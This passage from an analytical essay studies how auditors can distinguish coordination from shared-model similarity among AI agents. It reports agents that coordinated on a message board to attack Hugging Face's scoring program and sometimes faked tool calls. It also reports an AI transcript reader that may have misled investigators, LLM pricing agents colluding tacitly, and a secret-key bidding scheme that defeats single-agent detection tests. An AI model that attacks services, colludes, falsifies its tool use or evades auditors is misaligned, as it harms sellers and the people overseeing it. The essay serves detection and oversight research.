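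Comparing an agent with its own past removes only part of this problem, because the agent's understanding of the exercise changes even when the exercise doesn't. The agent that founded the board found it could create entries on the server, then worked for another seven hours before it concluded that its exercise was impossible and posted a request for help. An agent in that position might have turned to more drastic methods even if nobody had replied. In a before-and-after comparison, the whole change would look like an effect of contact.

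Murtuza's study of the wiki contains a simpler example of this error. Pages received an average of 0.6 fewer revisions in the seven days after the moderator deleted them than in the seven days before (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷), which Murtuza interprets as evidence that deletion suppressed activity. But agents made many of these pages for timed tasks, so revisions would soon have dropped off anyway. To separate the two effects, an analyst would need to compare the deleted pages with undeleted pages of the same age.

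### Agents that never found the board

The agents that never found the board are the matching control for the Hugging Face incident. Their records would show how many copies attacked Hugging Face on their own. That number may not be zero, because training affects every copy of a model, whether or not it has contact with others. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training had inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident.

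Comparing the board's users with all the other agents would still be unfair, because a smaller share of the others had impossible exercises. Suppose that, without any contact, 20 percent of agents with impossible exercises and 1 percent of agents without them would attack Hugging Face. If 90 percent of the board's users had impossible exercises, 18.1 percent of the users would attack (0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.01). If 35 percent of the other agents had impossible exercises, 7.7 percent of those agents would attack. The groups would differ by about ten percentage points even if no agent had sent a message.

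A better comparison would use agents working on the same exercise. OpenAI gave at least some exercises to several agents. For instance, the board's founder handed its notes to a newer agent with the same exercise and a much larger budget. If one agent found the board and another didn't, the difference can't come from the exercise. The comparison should also match running times, since an agent that stopped after an hour had less time both to find the board and to attack.

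Researchers would have to check these controls for contact elsewhere. The board was not the agents' only channel, and any that used other boards or file-sharing sites would not be isolated. Even agents that never exchanged messages could see which software packages others were installing, because they all used the same package store.

Wijk and colleagues could not make this comparison with the data they had. OpenAI selected most of their roughly 1,300 transcripts by searching for the board's address, and had picked an earlier set for signs of the intrusion. Neither method gives a fair sample of agents that never found the board. New control runs would also be difficult, because OpenAI deactivated the research model after the incident and restricted access to it. The best available controls for the model behind about 95 percent of the agents are therefore the other ExploitGym transcripts from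 July, if OpenAI has kept them.

### What private reasoning adds

The transcripts also contain the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes for itself as it works through a task. These can show why two agents did the same thing when their public actions can't.

Personal mailboxes on the board are a good example. On July 9, an agent created a folder for replies addressed to it and announced this to the others. About five hours later, another agent created a similar folder. An investigator with only the public record would probably conclude that the second agent had copied the first. But the second agent's reasoning shows that it was trying to fix the crowded main page, and it described a mailbox as a departure from the board's existing convention. Wijk and colleagues believe that it invented the idea independently. About eight hours after that, another agent inspected a mailbox that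 wasn't its own and reasoned that it would adopt "this new convention". Both cases left much the same public traces, but the second agent's mailbox is probably shared-model correlation, while the later agent's is imitation.

Reasoning records can also show whether agents are following orders or responding in the same way to the same news. The investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label their reasons, with more than one allowed. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail. In 97 of the transcripts, the agent showed interest in the scoring program, and in 89 it showed interest in solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. So most of the agents seem to have joined because they learned from the board of an opportunity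 that suited their own goals. This still counts as coordination, because the information came from other agents, but it was less centrally directed than the public record of assignments might suggest.

Agents often understood posts that seemed too short to make sense on their own. The investigators suggest that the agents may have had implicit shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. An outsider who judged the messages only by their wording could therefore underestimate how much they conveyed.

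An agent's reasoning records what it believed, which may be wrong. When other agents began posting on the board, the agent that had started it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. It apparently did not realise that they had followed its own first post, as the order of the posts and the other agents' transcripts show. An auditor who relied only on the first agent's reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the others had discovered messaging independently.

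About 7 percent of the transcripts contain tool calls that agents had faked. The faked calls that the investigators found were small tests, and the investigators saw no sign that agents had tried to disguise their reasoning. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found it adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

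Private reasoning may also become less informative. Nolan reports that, in OpenAI's tests of its newer model Astra, the model's chain of thought could reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

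## Can collusion without communication be detected?

Isolated copies are a misleading control when the copies cause harm without any contact. Suppose the two furniture retailers' agents run on a model that tends to bid 80 for stock worth 100, and agents on different models would have pushed the price to 90. Isolated copies of the model also bid 80, so the auditor finds no excess similarity and correctly reports no sign of contact. The seller still gets 10 less for every lot than it would have from agents on different models.

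The retailers' agents could reach 80 in two ways. Each may prefer low bids and ignore the other, which is shared-model correlation. Or each may watch the published bids and keep its own bids low as long as its rival does. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it counts as coordination because the agents respond to each other. But if the auditor lets pairs of control copies see each other's published bids, as the retailers' agents could, the controls may keep their bids low for the same reason.

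*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer, Tosato and colleagues) found substantial tacit collusion among agents that had only been told to maximise profit. Prompts against collusion made little difference or pushed prices close to monopoly levels. The agents' written reasoning didn't help to identify the collusion. When the researchers changed prices by adjusting the models' activations, language-model judges given the reasoning could not detect the change (correlation 0.025, p = 0.867).

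### Bids that look competitive one at a time

In these cases, an auditor who knows the competitive price can at least see that bids are too low. Xu and colleagues construct a case where even this check fails. They split each bid into a part that public information explains and an unexplained remainder. The remainders are independent when bidders compete, but conspirators make theirs move together without changing the distribution of any one bidder's remainder.

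They can do this without exchanging messages if they share a secret key beforehand. Each agent combines the key with the public details of the auction to compute a number *z* that looks random to outsiders but is the same for all conspirators. It then mixes *z* with a random number of its own, *e*:

√ρ × *z* + √(1 − ρ) × *e*

Both numbers and their mixture follow a standard normal distribution, whatever the value of ρ. At ρ = 0 the remainders are independent, and at ρ = 1 they differ only in each bidder's scale.

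A test of one agent's bids can't distinguish honest agents from conspirators if their lists of bids have the same distribution. If it flags 5 percent of honest agents, it will also flag 5 percent of conspirators. Its power (the probability of flagging a guilty case) therefore equals its false-positive rate, however much data it has. Tests that compare two agents don't have this weakness, and in simulations they reached a power of 1 on the same data.

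The conspiracy can still be profitable. Suppose two buyers' bids are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the seller receives the higher bid.

- If the bids are identical, the higher bid is just either buyer's bid, which averages 1/2.
- If they are independent, the probability that both are below *x* is *x*², and the higher bid averages 2/3.
- If they are opposed, so that one buyer bids *u* when the other bids 1 − *u*, the higher bid is always between 1/2 and 1 and averages 3/4.

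Each buyer's own bids look the same whether the buyers bid independently, bid alike or take turns bidding high. Compared with independent bidding, the seller would earn a quarter less if the buyers bid alike and more if they took turns bidding high.

Conspirators who match their bids don't always gain when the seller loses. If two conspirators value the item at 1 and an outsider always bids 0.9, matching each other's bids lowers their combined profit from 0.0093 to 0.0050, because they win less often. But in simulations where the outsiders' bids also varied unpredictably, matching was profitable in every configuration Xu and colleagues tried.

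The conspirators also need a fresh shared number for each auction. If *z* partly carries over from one auction to the next, each agent's bids become correlated over time, which a test of that agent alone can detect. With a carry-over of 0.5, the correlation between successive remainders was 0.40.

Language models may not need a key, because copies given the same auction details already respond to them in similar ways. But with a shared model, each agent's bids won't necessarily look competitive. The retailers' model bids too low on average, so it would fail a price test even if its copies' remainders were independent.

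### How much do language models' bids move together?

In Xu and colleagues' auction experiment with twenty models, whether collusion without communication could be detected depended on the temperature and on what the auditor controlled for. Different models' bids were almost uncorrelated once the auditor accounted for every visible feature of the orders. For deployments of the same model at temperature 0.3, a simple correction for all six features left a correlation of 0.059, close to the result of the stricter correction described below.

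The next table gives the same-model correlations with their 95 percent intervals.

| Temperature | Two features controlled for | All features, with curves and interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.147 (0.067 to 0.228) | 0.070 (−0.025 to 0.154) |
| 0.3 | 0.110 (0.069 to 0.158) | 0.053 (0.030 to 0.078) |
| 0.6 | 0.066 (0.023 to 0.102) | 0.009 (−0.025 to 0.031) |
| 1.0 | 0.028 (−0.004 to 0.057) | −0.008 (−0.032 to 0.014) |
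| 1.4 | 0.028 (−0.004 to 0.062) | −0.004 (−0.024 to 0.015) |

Under the stricter correction, only the interval at 0.3 excludes zero. The headline figure of 0.053 is therefore the one clear result of five.

The paper's abstract and results give p = 0.002 for the temperature trend, but its introduction says the trend is not significant at conventional levels with five temperature points. The appendix helps explain the difference. The test that gives p = 0.002 shuffles temperature labels within each developer's data and uses all the pairs of agents. A test that ranks only the five averages gives p = 0.083, because 10 of the 120 possible orders are at least as close to a perfect trend, in either direction, as the observed one. The first test uses far more information, so the trend is probably real, though it isn't quite monotonic under the strict correction because the last value is slightly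 higher than the one before it.

A correlation of 0.053 would cost a seller very little. If two bids are normally distributed with mean 100, standard deviation 10 and correlation *r*, the higher one averages

100 + 10 × √((1 − *r*) / π)

This gives 105.64 for independent bids, 105.49 at a correlation of 0.053 and 103.99 at 0.5. A shared tendency to bid two points too low would lower the figure more than the correlation Xu and colleagues measured.

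### Honest bidders who already move together

An auditor who compares pairs still has to set a threshold, and honest pairs may be highly correlated. Xu and colleagues measured this in an Ethereum market where companies called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have them added to the blockchain. The data covers 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days.

To flag at most 5 percent of honest pairs, a screen needs a threshold at the 95th percentile of their correlations. This threshold was 0.81 after Xu and colleagues removed pairs known to belong to one operator, and 0.50 after they also removed pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time. If sampling error were the only source of correlation, a threshold of about 0.026 would be enough after 20,000 rounds, even with a correction for the number of pairs. Collecting more data therefore wouldn't remove most of the correlation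 between honest bidders. Xu and colleagues estimate that a coalition of five could stay just below 0.50 and still take about 4.6 percent of the sellers' revenue.

The range from 0.50 to 0.81 depends on which bidders count as honest. Xu and colleagues count every pair not known to share an operator, so undetected conspirators would push the threshold up. Removing bidders with similar timing could lower it if some of them are real competitors. A market of AI agents could have a very different threshold.

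Xu and colleagues count independent decision-makers instead of looking for conspirators. They use the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares, with each bidder's share based on how often it held the leading bid. In one day's data, the index was 0.066 for 40 bidding identities and 0.228 when they grouped the identities into 23 operators. Dividing one by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized bidders, which fell from about 15 to about 4.

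The count is more useful when somebody can check who operates each identity. Correlation distinguished known same-operator pairs from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.951, but the positive examples came from only six operators. At one threshold, clustering by behaviour alone split one operator's five identities and merged two operators with different labels. For AI agents, somebody would also have to decide how much a shared model matters. Treating all copies of a model as one bidder would greatly overstate their dependence if their correlation is only 0.053.

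### Shared costs in bid-rigging cases

Economists faced a similar problem in auctions for public works. *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) derives two tests from a model of competitive bidding. The first, conditional independence, requires firms' bids to be unrelated after accounting for costs that all the firms can observe. The second, exchangeability, requires costs alone to determine how firms bid. If two firms swapped costs, they should swap bids, and a firm shouldn't bid less aggressively against one rival than against another with the same costs.

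They applied the tests to road-surfacing contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas from 1994 to 1998. They predicted each bid from the firm's distance to the site, its spare capacity, its experience in the state and its rivals' positions, then measured whether the unexplained parts of different firms' bids were correlated. Of the 23 pairs of firms with enough bids on the same contracts to test, four failed the independence test and one failed the exchangeability test. Only two of these five pairs had often bid on the same contracts, and both included the market's largest firm, whose owner had gone to prison for bid rigging in the 1980s.

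Bajari and Ye didn't conclude that these firms were colluding, because the firms might share a cost that the auditor can't see. Suppose two firms always get a quote from the same subcontractor. If the quote is low, both bid low. Writing the unexplained part of each bid as a shared part *h* plus an independent part *e*, with *e* equally variable for both firms, the correlation is

Var(*h*) / (Var(*h*) + Var(*e*))

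If two firms use the same subcontractor, and its quote accounts for a quarter of the unexplained variance in each firm's bids, the unexplained parts of their bids have a correlation of 0.25 without any collusion. A shared base model has the same effect, because its output for an auction affects both bids.

When Bajari and Ye first ran their analysis without the variable for experience in each state, many pairs failed. They described the pattern to contractors, who immediately suggested that the analysis had left out familiarity with state regulations. An auditor of AI agents has an easier job in one respect, since the possible hidden causes are fairly well known and isolated copies of the agents can reproduce them.

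The direction of the correlation can also help distinguish collusion from a shared model. For one suspicious pair of firms, the unexplained parts of their bids had a correlation of −0.52 over 67 contracts. Bajari and Ye could not think of a shared cost that would make one firm bid high when the other bid low. Phoney bids would produce this pattern, because the ring's chosen loser has to bid above its chosen winner. Like a shared cost, a shared model would usually push bids in the same direction, so a strong negative correlation between copies of a model would be harder to explain without collusion, unless their prompts gave them different roles.

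Guilty firms can also pass both tests. If every firm in a market multiplies its competitive bid by 1.1, the bids remain independent given costs and are still exchangeable. The price level changes but the dependence doesn't, which is the reverse of the conspiracy Xu and colleagues describe. Auditors therefore need to check both the price level and the dependence between bids.

*Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels* (Imhof, 2017) applied the tests to a cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino, where every road-building firm attended weekly meetings and the group rigged every contract from 1999 to April 2005. Even so, 89 percent of the pairs of firms passed the independence test and 68 percent passed the exchangeability test. When Imhof kept only contracts that one firm in the pair had won while the other submitted a deliberately losing bid, 69 percent of pairs failed the independence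 test. But an investigator may not know in advance which losing bids are fake.

Some tests avoid the problem of hidden common costs by looking for bids that no profit-seeking competitor would make. *Missing Bids* analyses data in which few other bids are close to the winning bid, so a winner could often have asked for slightly more and still won. If raising a bid by 1 percent reduces the chance of winning by less than 1 percent, the higher bid increases expected profit even for a firm with no costs. Competitors should therefore have raised their bids, whatever they knew about one another's costs. Xu and colleagues accept that screens of this kind can work. However, these screens assume that bidders try to maximise profit, and a language model might ask for too little just because it bids badly.

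### Landlords who use the same pricing software

Pricing software is a closer parallel to a shared base model, since rival firms take advice from the same supplier. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) models a developer that sells a pricing algorithm to competing firms. In the model, adopters' average price rises with the share of firms that have adopted if the firms coordinate their adoption decisions, but stays the same if they decide independently. Harrington also cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins in markets with two or three stations rose only when every station in the market had adopted algorithmic pricing.

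*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) studied American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019, when two pricing programs dominated the market. Landlords who used either one cut rents faster in the recession and raised them faster in the recovery, which suggests the software responded better to demand. But where more of the neighbouring buildings used the same program, users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. The share of neighbouring buildings using the other program had no significant effect.

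This resembles the contrast between same-model and different-model agents, and it has a similar innocent explanation. If costs rose together in buildings that used the same program, rents and vacancies could both rise without coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore estimated each building's costs twice, once assuming that landlords maximised their own profits and once assuming that users of the same program maximised their joint profits. They then tested which set of estimates was less related to outside variables that shouldn't affect costs.

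The test favoured joint profits among users of the same program, but found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different ones. The estimated difference in 2019 averaged $25 a month per apartment. This is substantial evidence of harm, though it depends on the demand model and the choice of outside variables. Calder-Wang and Kim say they did not detect any act of coordination and can't explain how the software produced these prices.

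Pooling information could also make prices more alike. In Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal's model in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, sellers' prices became more correlated when an algorithm could use information about rivals' demand, especially when one developer designed all the algorithms. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary paper by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), tries to separate this effect from collusion by working out which rents would be possible without collusion under any pattern of shared information.

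### Collusion, or a harm of another kind?

Lawyers and economists disagree about whether unplanned parallel pricing should count as collusion. US antitrust law has generally tolerated tacit collusion, partly because courts could not order firms to ignore each other's prices. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) argues that algorithms change this because a court can identify the mechanism that keeps prices high and order its removal without banning useful software. Sethi considers such coordination a tacit agreement even if the firms never made a joint decision, shared private information or had a common intention, and argues that a law meant to protect consumers should not depend on those formalities.

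The US Department of Justice has taken a partly overlapping position. In a case about hotel-pricing software, it argued that the law covers tacit agreements and forbids competitors to delegate important pricing decisions to a common entity, even if they never communicate directly. But delegation still requires the firms to act, and two retailers that buy a general-purpose model and write their own prompts have not obviously delegated their bids in this sense.

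Others argue that governments can act on the harm even if it isn't collusion. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) argues that a single firm with a better algorithm can start a price rise in a competitive market. Since antitrust law cannot reach this, the paper proposes rules on when and how firms set prices. Riemer and colleagues want models to pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions, which would remove the need to prove an agreement.

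*A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* (Harrington, 2026) distinguishes three cases that these arguments can conflate. A supplier and its customers may agree to fix prices, or they may agree to exchange information in a way that weakens competition. The supplier may also raise prices without its customers asking for it or knowing about it. In the third case, prices still rise, but it would be unfair to accuse the customers of conspiring.

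The same distinction applies to AI agents. It is reasonable to call the result collusion if two agents hold back because each has learned to expect the other to do so, but not if each would bid low whatever the other did. Authorities can sometimes agree on remedies without deciding whether there was collusion. In November 2025, the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement that would require RealPage, a supplier of rental-pricing software, to change its business, according to Paul Weiss' *Practical Takeaways from the DOJ's Algorithmic Pricing Settlement*.

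### Changing one thing and watching the other agent

An auditor who can intervene has an advantage over one who only compares records, because shared-model correlation and coordination can produce the same past bids but should lead to different responses to some changes.

| Change | If behaviour changes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Put one agent on a different model | If the likeness falls, it depended on the shared model, though a plan may also need both agents to run on that model | Identical weights were not necessary; common facts, similar models, contact or a plan could explain the likeness |
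| Raise the temperature | A fall in likeness is weak evidence, because noise hides both shared habits and planned matches | The likeness has a cause strong enough to survive the noise, such as an explicit instruction |
| Cut a private channel | If the likeness or the harm falls, messages contributed to it | The agents may share a model, watch public bids or follow an earlier plan |
| Alter one agent's private input | If the other agent's bids change, information passed between them | The auditor found no response, but both agents may still follow a fixed plan |

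The last test is the most informative, because it doesn't depend on how alike the agents normally are. Suppose a retailer lets an auditor tell its agent, in a random half of 200 auctions, that the retailer's warehouse is nearly full. The rival's agent has no legitimate way to know this before it bids. If the rival's bids have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the difference between its average bids in the two halves is 10 × √(2/100) ≈ 1.4. A difference of 4 would be strong evidence of a link between the agents, even if they are copies of one model. The auditor would have to mix the two kinds of auction in random order, so that the rival couldn't learn the pattern from published results.

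This test would miss conspirators who use a secret key, since neither responds to the other's private information. An auditor could give the two agents different reference numbers for the same auction. If the agents apply the key to that number, they will compute different values of *z*, and the excess correlation will disappear. Irrelevant text can also change a language model's output, so the auditor should check whether isolated copies show the same drop.

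*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with two of the other changes. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded for 30 rounds in a market with a competitive price of $90. The average trade price was $90.52 when the sellers could message each other and $87.71 when they could not. The 95 percent intervals overlap, so the effect on trade prices is uncertain, but the sellers' asking prices also became higher and more alike with the message channel. Sellers with the channel made less total profit on average, so an auditor should measure outcomes as well as similarity.

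Agrawal and colleagues also varied the sellers' models. The average price was $91.44 with five GPT-4.1 sellers, $88.63 with five Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, and $89.37 with three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers. If each model priced the same way regardless of which models the other sellers used, we might expect a mixed-group average of about $90.32 (0.6 × 91.44 + 0.4 × 88.63), which is within that group's interval. The prices are therefore not clear evidence that copies of one model cooperated especially well.

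An auditor can also replace a model to measure harm without a finding of collusion. If the seller's revenue rises after one retailer changes models, the original arrangement was costing the seller money, but the increase may come from the new model bidding higher rather than from the agents bidding less alike. To isolate the cost of bidding alike, the auditor can take the existing bids, shuffle the unexplained part of one agent's bids across auctions, and recalculate the highest bids. Xu and colleagues use this calculation, though they warn that the estimated loss depends heavily on how the auditor separates the explained and unexplained parts of the bids.

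For shared pricing software, Harrington suggests auditing the algorithm itself by varying the share of firms that use it. If the algorithm recommends higher prices when that share rises, and does so under many demand conditions, the developer probably designed it to serve an agreement. A comparable test for language models would vary how many rivals run on the same model. Telling the agents how many rivals share their model may not be enough, since Ballestero and colleagues found that models barely reacted to learning that a partner was an identical copy.

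Suspects who know about a test may change how they collude. In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) showed a random group of Japanese firms evidence of illegal bid rigging. Afterwards, the researchers' test no longer rejected competition for those firms, but other evidence suggested that they were still colluding. *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"*, by Nazzini and Henderson, describes what may be a similar case in Alberta's electricity market. In 2013, a regulator reported that firms might be marking their anonymous bids so that rivals could recognise them. The obvious patterns then disappeared, and the accuracy of a classifier that identified firms fell from 86 percent, but it recovered to 82 percent within three months.
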